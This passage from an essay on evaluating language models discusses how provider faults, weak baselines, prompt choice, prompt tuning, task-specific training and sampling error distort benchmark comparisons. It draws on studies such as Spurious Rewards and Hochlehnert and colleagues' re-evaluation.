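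Many researchers pay a *provider*, a company that hosts open models and answers requests over the internet, instead of running the models themselves. Epoch AI calls the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, particularly for open models. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut replies off below the limit they advertised. Evaluating gpt-oss-120b properly on this benchmark takes more than 32,000 tokens, which some providers don't allow. Newer models fared noticeably worse than established ones, which makes recent releases harder to compare.

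Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times in this test and then scored it as a wrong answer. It did so to expose the providers' faults, and for its public results it normally makes sure that no errors remain. In an ordinary rerun the same rule would quietly lower the baseline. If a share $e$ of requests fails for reasons unrelated to the question, a model whose true score is $S$ gets

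$$
S_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)\,S
$$

If a model's true score is 80% and 5% of requests fail, counting the failures as wrong answers lowers its score to 76%. Excluding failed requests would fix this only if they failed at random, but timeouts are more common on hard questions because the replies are longer. It is safer to resend those questions until each gets a proper reply. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the limit is a different case, because the failure may be the model's rather than the provider's.

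Some faults produce no error message. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a test in which the company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b through eleven providers on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question American maths competition. The model ran at high reasoning effort, and the scores are medians over 32 runs.

| Provider | First test (%) | After fixes, 20 August 2025 (%) |
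|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was harder to spot because the replies would have looked normal. A Microsoft employee explained that the company had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. A researcher who used Azure that month to rerun the baseline could have reported that a new model scoring 87% was 7 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, when it was 6 points behind.

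Epoch AI caught a similar fault at Amazon because the model scored the same at all three effort levels. A quick check for this is to run a few questions at two levels and compare the lengths of the replies. OpenAI publishes a compatibility test that providers can use to verify their set-up for the gpt-oss models. For most models, the developer's own service is the natural reference, and the control in the first step would expose a gap as large as Azure's.

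### Seven papers with low baselines

Chandak and colleagues criticised seven papers for low baselines. In each, the researchers had run the model themselves before and after training, rather than copying someone else's score. In three of the papers they rewarded a model for its own confidence, in one they trained it on a single example, and in another they used rewards unrelated to the right answer.

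That last paper, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), is the clearest case. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward, including a random one that each reply had a 50% chance of receiving, whatever it contained. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, most of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

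Chandak and colleagues compared the 49.4% with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured for the same untrained model in a standardised evaluation. The table shows each gain recalculated with 64.3% as the baseline.

| Reward during training | Reported gain | Score after training (%) | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
| The model's own majority answer | +27.1 | 76.5 | +12.2 |
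| Incorrect answers | +24.1 | 73.5 | +9.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, less than a third of the gain from random rewards remains. Random rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct ones by the original figures, but 46% by the corrected ones. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes the dispute and adds that some of the gain remains even with a correct baseline.

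A commenter on the essay objected that this subtraction is itself an unmatched comparison. If the better protocol added 15 points to every model, the trained one would score about 86% and the gain would be as large as before. Write $T$ for the model trained with random rewards, $B$ for the untrained model, and $w$ and $s$ for the weaker and stronger protocols. The corrected figure relates to the matched gain like this:

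$$
\underbrace{S(T,s)-S(B,s)}_{\text{matched gain}}=\underbrace{S(T,w)-S(B,s)}_{6.5}+\big[S(T,s)-S(T,w)\big]
$$

The term in brackets is how much the better protocol raises the trained model's score, which nobody in the discussion had measured. If it is between 0 and 14.9 points, the amount the untrained model gained, the matched gain is between 6.5 and 21.4 points.

The three replied that they would ideally evaluate every model in one reliable set-up, but that to the best of their knowledge the papers had not released their trained models. They said their main point was that if different settings alone can raise accuracy, it is doubtful that the training improves reasoning. The commenter suggested a milder conclusion, that the papers give too little evidence to be confident in their claims, and the three accepted it. That conclusion seems right to me given the evidence at the time, but we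 can conclude more from later experiments.

### Later evidence on the disputed gain

In the full version of their paper, Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts in their own set-up.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score before training (%) | Replies with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
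| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum...") | 68.8 | 84.1 |

With the prompt from the standardised evaluation, the untrained model scored 61.6%, so the prompt probably accounts for about 12 of the 15 disputed points. The default and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts contain the same sentence, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. The default prompt has this sentence in the system message. SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question, below a generic system message, which raised the score by 13.8 points.

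Unreadable answers explain only part of this. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt but scored higher. Assuming unreadable answers were counted as wrong, 63% of readable answers were correct with the default prompt and 82% with the placeholder text.

The placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. However, Shao and colleagues chose it as a striking example and say that random text doesn't always help. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they acknowledge that this sensitivity to prompts leads papers to report different baselines, but maintain that their results hold across prompts.

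To support this, the team repeated the training with each prompt and tested each model with the prompt it was trained on. The models trained with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores, which is good evidence that the training works with more than one prompt. Their starting scores were up to 13.8 points apart, which implies that the size of the gain depends on the prompt. A better prompt helped the untrained model far more than the trained one. Chandak and colleagues' argument depends on this interaction, and the commenter was right that they hadn't shown it.

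The gain from random rewards with a good prompt is still uncertain. These runs were about half as long as the main one, in which the random-reward model had reached only 65.0% after 150 steps and finished at 70.8%. Measured from the 63.2% obtained with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, those scores would be gains of about 2 and 8 points. Each trained model was also run with only its own prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how the original trained model would do with a better one.

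Researchers can now test that directly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) ran a trained model from the project, so the missing weights have become available. The project's code repository, also called *Spurious Rewards*, gives commands for scoring both the untrained and trained models. According to the repository, an exact match requires the same type of graphics processor and the same division of the work, even at a temperature of 0. The commands for the untrained and trained models specify different types of processor, so a strict comparison should run both on the same machine.

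An independent replication, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), concludes that the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely reflect adaptation to the template. Training only raised the model's accuracy to about what the untrained model achieves without a template. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% without a template, close to the 70.8% from training with random rewards. Training with correct rewards reached 78.5%, well above both, so a better prompt doesn't account for that gain.

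Shao and colleagues describe more specifically what the training changes. Before training, 65% of the model's replies contained Python code, though it could not run any. Those replies were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of replies with code to over 95%. Just making the model begin its replies with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. So a prompt that gives one model a fair baseline can make another's much too low.

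The revised abstract of February 2026 keeps the 21.4-point figure, but Shao and colleagues now write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which is close to their critics' view. Even the first version suggested that the training draws out abilities the model already has. Why random rewards work at all is a separate dispute, which the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes as unresolved, partly because the competing studies used different prompts. One explanation is that the model had seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the surprising training results appear only on tasks the model is already good at, while standard reinforcement learning also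 works on harder tasks.

Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has a similar baseline problem. It reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9, though this comparison also mixes protocols. Wang and colleagues had used Qwen's official evaluation program, so even the developer's own software doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. They acknowledge that fixing the model's answer format may account for much of the improvement from some training examples and a large part of the gain from training on a full dataset.

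### What controlled re-evaluations found

Hochlehnert and colleagues did what the commenter had asked for, but with different trained models. They ran each trained model and the model it started from on six maths benchmarks, using the same software and hardware, a suitable chat template, and sampling settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The table gives some of the results.

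| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained** | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 86.6 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
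| DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The models in bold are the starting points for reinforcement learning in the rows below them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger model, and most claims of further improvement on it failed. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of its three models. STILL-3 and Light-R1 didn't improve significantly either. II-Thought and FastCuRL made modest gains that mostly didn't carry over to the 2025 AIME. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across benchmarks.

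The gains on Qwen's base models held up much better. In a matched comparison, SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero beat untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, so reinforcement learning still helped when the baseline was run with a good protocol. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher still on that benchmark, and the three showed little or no improvement on the 2025 AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, was the exception among the models trained by reinforcement learning, beating Qwen's instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks.

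These results also bear on the dispute over random rewards. The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% under the stronger protocol, while Shao and colleagues' model trained on correct answers scored 78.5% under the weaker one. If the stronger protocol added 15 points to trained models too, Shao and colleagues' model would reach about 93%, far above the other three. This evidence is indirect because the training methods differ, but it suggests that most of the 15-point gain is specific to the untrained model.

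The re-evaluation doesn't show that prompts caused the failed claims, because it changed many parts of the protocol at once. In the original papers, token limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 and temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and some scores came from a single run while others were averages of 64. On AIME 2024, moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs changed one model's score by 4.5 points and left another's unchanged. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so random variation between runs could account for much of the remaining difference.

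In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) kept the models' replies the same and changed only one part of the protocol, the answer extraction. Lyu ran base models and their trained successors on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu scored every reply once with extraction programs from public code, most of which look for a boxed answer first, and once with a single program that also accepts an answer stated in the text. For four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the single program.

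About 82% of the reported gain was therefore a change in where the models wrote their answers. If the extraction program takes the place of the prompt in the four-cell notation, the missing 18.5 points are the interaction. The share was 77% when other language models read a sample of the replies instead. It was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box, so stating the format didn't make the comparison fair. These figures cover only comparisons where the public programs found a clear gain, and including all comparisons with any reported change lowers the share to 75%.

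The problem didn't extend to the maths benchmarks. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable answers from both untrained and trained models were already in a box, and programs that read the last box showed almost no false gain. The improvements that Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed on MATH-500 are therefore unlikely to come from boxing alone. Format also accounted for almost none of the reported gain on a pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training method. The size of the effect is hard to predict, but anyone who has kept the replies can measure it by scoring them again on an ordinary processor, without rerunning either model.

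## Choosing prompts that are fair to both models

A rerun shows how two models compare under the new team's prompt and the old team's prompt. Neither prompt has a special claim to be the right one, and researchers who plan a comparison from the start can choose differently. They can give all models one shared prompt, search for the best prompt for each model, or average over many prompts. These policies answer different questions, so they can produce different winners even when the scores contain no random error. In this invented example, two models run under three prompts:

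| Score (%) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Best prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 72 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Model B | 60 | 76 | 65 | 76 | 67 |
| A minus B | +10 | −4 | +6 | −4 | +4 |

With a shared prompt, A leads by 10 points or trails by 4, depending on the prompt. B scores higher when each model gets its best prompt, but A scores higher on average across the prompts. A company that will build a product around one carefully tested prompt should choose B, but A is the better choice if users will write their own prompts.

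### One shared prompt

Giving both models the same prompt shows which one does better on identical input, so a gap in their scores can't come from a difference in prompts. This approach also takes little effort, and outsiders can repeat the test without having to judge whether the team worked as hard on the baseline as on its own model.

The main objection is that the prompt may suit one model by accident. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared base models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. It tested them on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, in two formats. In the *cloze* format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this format, the older and newer models differed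 by 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant. When the prompt listed the options, as MMLU prompts do, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points.

All the models got the same prompt within each format, yet the choice of format created a lead of more than 11 points. On MMLU, the opposite switch, from multiple choice to cloze, cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to less than 1. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they know more. Testing all the models again with a second shared prompt in a different format is an easy way to check for this problem.

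### The best prompt for each model

Tuning the prompt separately for each model shows which one does better after a serious effort with each. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that companies commonly optimise the prompt for whichever model they use, so a benchmark that gives every model the same prompt doesn't measure the performance they will get. The paper finds that optimisation can change the ranking, as it did on five of the seven benchmarks in Aali and colleagues' experiment, and recommends it for choosing a model for a particular task.

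Prompt optimisation can also change the ranking of newer models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied six optimisers to eight recent models on chess puzzles, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook Luna and Muse. The 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline evaluations cost about $800, so tuning on a small benchmark need not be expensive. However, the paper tests each combination of model and optimiser at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. With nearly 50 combinations, two or three would look like improvements even if no optimiser worked.

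The case against individual tuning is that it compares systems, each made up of a model and a prompt, and favors the model whose prompt received more work. Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on MMLU disappeared once Microsoft put similar effort into prompting GPT-4. A tuned result can also go out of date without any change in the models if somebody finds a better prompt.

Using the same optimiser for every model doesn't entirely solve this. In the chess experiment, the meta-model, which helps the optimisers improve the prompts, was Gemini 3.5 Flash. It is closely related to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that moved up the ranking. That may be a coincidence, but a model could plausibly write prompts that suit closely related models. Optimisation also made evaluation more expensive for every model except one, so part of a tuned model's gain may come from longer prompts or replies.

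### An average over many prompts

A model's average score across many wordings of a prompt shows how well it does when nobody has chosen the prompt with care. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proposed evaluating models this way. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks and kept the versions that people judged correct, about 240 per task for a set of simple word tasks and 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard. They then tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions with each version.

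On 15 of the 25 tasks, the models' rankings mostly disagreed under at least one pair of wordings. T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, came first on one BIG-bench Hard task with one wording and ninth with another. But these pairs were the extremes among thousands. Across all the wordings, rankings were more stable on BIG-bench Hard, whose tasks are the closest to reasoning benchmarks, than on word tasks such as finding a rhyme. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard and between 0.27 and 0.54 on the word tasks.

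Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on what the score is for. Write $\varepsilon(M,i)$ for the accuracy of model $M$ with instruction $i$, from a set $I$ of instructions. They define three measures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{MaxP}&=\max_{i\in I}\varepsilon(M,i)\\
\text{AvgP}&=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\varepsilon(M,i)\\
\text{CPS}&=\text{MaxP}\cdot\big[1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP})\big]
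\end{aligned}
$$

They recommend the maximum to people building a specific application, and the average to developers presenting a new model. The combined performance score (CPS) is the maximum, lowered if the average is far below it. It suits a product such as a chatbot that must handle many tasks and phrasings. In the invented example, A has a combined score of 0.713 and B has 0.692, so A ranks higher despite its lower maximum.

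A model's maximum and average scores across instructions can differ greatly. On the rhyming task, a Falcon model with 7 billion parameters scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. Some of this gap may come from formatting failures, since many of the models scored almost nothing on a large share of the wordings. Hua and colleagues studied answer scoring partly in response to such findings, and they got much more stable rankings when a language model judged the answers.

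Averaging scores over several wordings of a prompt makes it harder to cherry-pick a favorable one and reduces the influence of any wording that happens to suit one model. It also corrects for a bias in standard prompts. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average over rewordings in 72.5% of cases. A model may have seen the original wording in training, which would give it an advantage in any comparison that uses only that wording.

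An average depends on which prompts are in the set. If somebody adds three rewordings of Prompt 2 to the example, and both models score the same on them as on Prompt 2 itself, both averages become 71.5. A's 4-point lead disappears, although neither model has changed. There is no natural population of prompts from which to draw a fair sample, but researchers can at least fix the list before they see any scores. They can also average within each type of prompt before averaging across types, so that near-copies don't count several times.

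The set of prompts can be small. Hua and colleagues used 12 templates, and on ARC-Challenge the variation in scores and the stability of the rankings closely matched what they found with more than 100. Estimating an average over many prompts can also take little compute. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen wording, so one pass through the benchmark covered many prompts. They repeated this 20 times to get a steadier estimate. It also isn't necessary to check every rewording by hand, since leaving the faulty ones in hardly changed the rankings.

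Later studies of prompt sensitivity mostly support the idea. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend it for embedding benchmarks, and *Brittlebench* applies it to damaged and reworded questions.

### Matching the policy to the claim

In May 2026, OpenAI advised evaluators to decide what they want to claim before choosing a set-up. Its guidance treats a controlled comparison and a test of capability under strong elicitation as separate claims with separate requirements. The guidance is about agent harnesses, but the same reasoning applies to prompt templates.

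| | Controlled comparison | Capability under strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One system outperforms another under a shared set-up | A system can do a type of task when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance |
| Set-up | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen in advance | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
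| What to report | Tasks, tools, scoring method, harness, budget, token efficiency or cost, and known limitations | Harness and tools, guidance on elicitation, budget or effort allowed, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed capability |

A shared prompt suits a controlled comparison, while tuning the prompt for each model suits strong elicitation. Averaging over prompts is closest to the "fixed set of standardized harnesses" that the guidance allows in a controlled comparison. OpenAI wants evaluators who compare two systems under different optimised set-ups to label the result as a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison. Neither label would have fitted Google's headline comparison for Gemini Ultra, because only one of the two scores came from a specially developed method.

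The guidance suggests Codex CLI as a common harness for coding tasks, but a shared harness can favor one model, just as a shared prompt can. Codex is OpenAI's product, and OpenAI's models may well be better adapted to it than their rivals are. Outsiders can at least inspect its open code and run a second harness as a check.

OpenAI also warns against treating a score as the most a model can achieve while the score is still rising with effort. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the token budget, to 100 million, raised performance by as much as 59%, and the results had not levelled off. Likewise, if the last few rounds of a prompt search were still finding better prompts, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

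### Why the best of many prompts scores too high

Anyone who tunes prompts on the test questions will overstate the model's score, even if no prompt is better than any other. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt it gets, and the test has 200 questions. The standard error of a single score is

$$
\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}
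$$

Some prompts will score above 70 by luck and others below, and the researcher reports the highest. With $K$ prompts, the expected highest score is roughly $70+c_K\sigma$, where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws. For 20 prompts, $c_K$ is about 1.87, so the best score will be around 76.

This overstates the effect somewhat, because real models always get some questions right and others wrong, whatever the prompt. The last column of the table assumes that the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always gets 20% wrong, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the rest correctly, so its true score is still 70%.

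| Prompts tried | Expected best score, every question uncertain (%) | Expected best score, one question in five uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 74 | 72 |
| 10 | 75 | 72 |
| 20 | 76 | 73 |
| 100 | 78 | 74 |

A team that tries 20 prompts on its own model, reports the best score, and tries only one prompt on an equally good baseline can expect a lead of 3 to 6 points. If both models get 20 tries, both scores are too high, but by roughly the same amount, so the gap between them is little affected. The gap still favors a model whose results vary more from prompt to prompt, because choosing the best of 20 prompts raises its score more.

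The same thing happens when developers choose among models instead of prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and published only the best. In a simulation, a model family with a lower average rating overtook a stronger one this way.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's test of six embedding models shows how far such selection can move a public ranking, although its tasks are not reasoning benchmarks. In the main text, bge-large rises from fifth place to third when it alone gets its best prompts. An appendix gives smaller changes, based on 1,000 rankings recalculated from random resamples of the tasks and prompts:

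| Model given its best prompts | Average rank with default prompts | Average rank with its best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| bge-large | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| bge-base | 5.35 | 4.38 |
| bge-small | 5.58 | 4.24 |

Neither of the top two models changed rank when given its best prompts, and bge-large's rise looks much less impressive than the main text suggests. Prompt choice mattered most for the lowest-ranked models. When one model got its best prompts and its rivals got their worst instead of their defaults, any of the six could rank first or close to it. A badly chosen prompt for the baseline may therefore distort a comparison more than a well-chosen prompt for the new model.

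### Tuning both models fairly

Researchers who choose individual tuning can avoid most of this bias with a few rules:

1. Set aside a development set, a group of questions that are not in the test.
2. Give each model the same optimiser, the same starting prompts and the same number of candidates.
3. Choose one prompt for each model by its score on the development set.
4. Write both prompts down, then run the test questions.

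If all the candidate prompts are equally good, the chosen prompt's score on the development set will overstate its accuracy, but its expected score on the test set is still 70%. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers who want the best score across prompts to confirm the chosen prompt on new samples.

For many benchmarks, researchers can choose prompts using similar questions that aren't in the test set. GSM8K comes with a training set. For GPQA Diamond, they can use the 250 questions of the main set that aren't in Diamond, and for a recent AIME they can use questions from earlier years. If no similar questions are available, they can divide the benchmark in half, choose prompts on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

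Each model should be tuned with the same number of candidate prompts and development questions, because an equal budget in dollars would give the more expensive model fewer tries. The starting prompts should include the prompt used for the published baseline and any that the baseline's developer recommends. The new model's team will still have an advantage that equal budgets can't remove, since it has had months to learn which prompts suit its model. An outside group that knows neither model well is in a better position to tune both fairly.

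A development set can also be too small to be useful. The optimiser had 35 questions for MMLU-Pro when it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score. With that many questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly 8 points. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the best prompt stays best on a different set of questions. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and ran three small models on five random selections of 50, 100 or 200 questions.

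The prompt that ranked first most often did so in only 20% to 80% of the repetitions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the number of questions. For Mistral, a different prompt ranked first in each of five selections of 200 MMLU questions. The overall order was more stable. On GSM8K with 200 questions, the rank correlation between selections averaged 0.88 for Mistral, yet three different prompts ranked first. Du and colleagues explain that weak prompts reliably do badly, while the strong ones score too similarly to rank reliably. A development set can therefore identify bad prompts to discard, and it probably matters little which of the strong prompts is chosen.

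Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts whose scores vary. Their rule picks the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound,

$$
\text{LCB}_i=\bar{s}_i-z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}
$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the prompt's average score over $K$ selections of questions, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $z$ sets the size of the penalty. They tested the rule by choosing a prompt on four selections and scoring it on the fifth. In one case it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2%. But over all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, it did better than picking the highest average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. That is weak evidence for the extra step.

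The GSM8K scores in this experiment are suspiciously low. The prompts chosen for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 23% and 35%, while the same model exceeded 84% in Pushkin and colleagues' test, which used a follow-up prompt to extract its final answers. The scoring program may have missed many correct answers, or the replies may have been cut short. In either case, the ranking would partly reflect which prompts produce answers the program can read. Researchers should rule out both problems on their own development set before tuning.

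### Giving every model the same training

A prompt can give only limited help to a model that has rarely seen a benchmark's type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same data before testing it. The data should resemble the task but exclude the test questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. They compare their approach with the response to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

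They applied this to 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To separate the newer models' lead from the effect of scale, they fitted the equation

$$
A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon
$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy from guessing and $\epsilon$ is random noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K before the extra training, and 0.5 points on both benchmarks afterwards.

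The researchers also checked whether they could create such a lead. They gave copies of the older models the task training, and the copies then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups got further task training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Training models equally on a task before testing them evens out their familiarity with the task and its format. A well-chosen prompt is also meant to provide this familiarity. After equal training, rankings agree more across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between pairs of rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

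The method takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,464 trained models, each the best of several runs at different learning rates, and left out models above 14 billion parameters. Many benchmarks also no longer come with training data, and the choice of substitute affects the scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16%. Shared training data, like a shared prompt, may therefore suit one model better than another.

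Wang and Heckel avoid a separate dataset by using reinforcement learning. They train each model first on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding replies that agree with the model's majority answer. To check for overfitting, they trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both. With this preparation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost caught up with most of the reasoning models that other teams had built from it. In published scores, those models led it by 27 points on average. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead.

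Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task and not from better reasoning. However, the 27-point starting figure is weak because it combines scores from different papers. The preparatory training is also similar to the training being tested. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the majority answer raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 27.1 points. The result shows that the base model can catch up if it gets similar training, but anyone using the models as released would still see a gap.

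Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction. They say equal training measures a model's potential after adaptation, and direct testing is still the way to find out how well it works now. Equal training may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models competing developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates a single equilibrium, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

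All of this requires access to the models' weights or a service for training them, which some commercial developers don't readily offer, so comparisons with those developers' models still depend on the choice of prompt.

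## Testing whether the gap exceeds prompt and sampling variation

Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score, even in a matched comparison. Researchers therefore have to check whether the gap they measured is larger than chance could produce. Chance affects the gap in three ways:

- The benchmark contains one particular set of questions, and another set of the same kind might have suited the old model better.
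- A model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, because its choice of tokens is partly random.
- The prompt is one of many that the researchers could reasonably have used.

A larger benchmark reduces the error from the choice of questions, and repeated runs reduce the error from random sampling. Researchers can reduce the error from the choice of prompt only by testing several prompts.

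### The error in a single score

The *standard error* of a score is roughly how far it typically falls from the average the model would get over many repetitions of the test. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

For a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.77\times0.23/198}\approx0.030$, or 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 71% to 83%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score. The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. It accounts for variation from the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, but not from the prompt.

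A gap between two scores has a larger error than either score, because both are uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$
\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}
$$

For two models scoring near 77% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.2 points, so a gap has to exceed about 8.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

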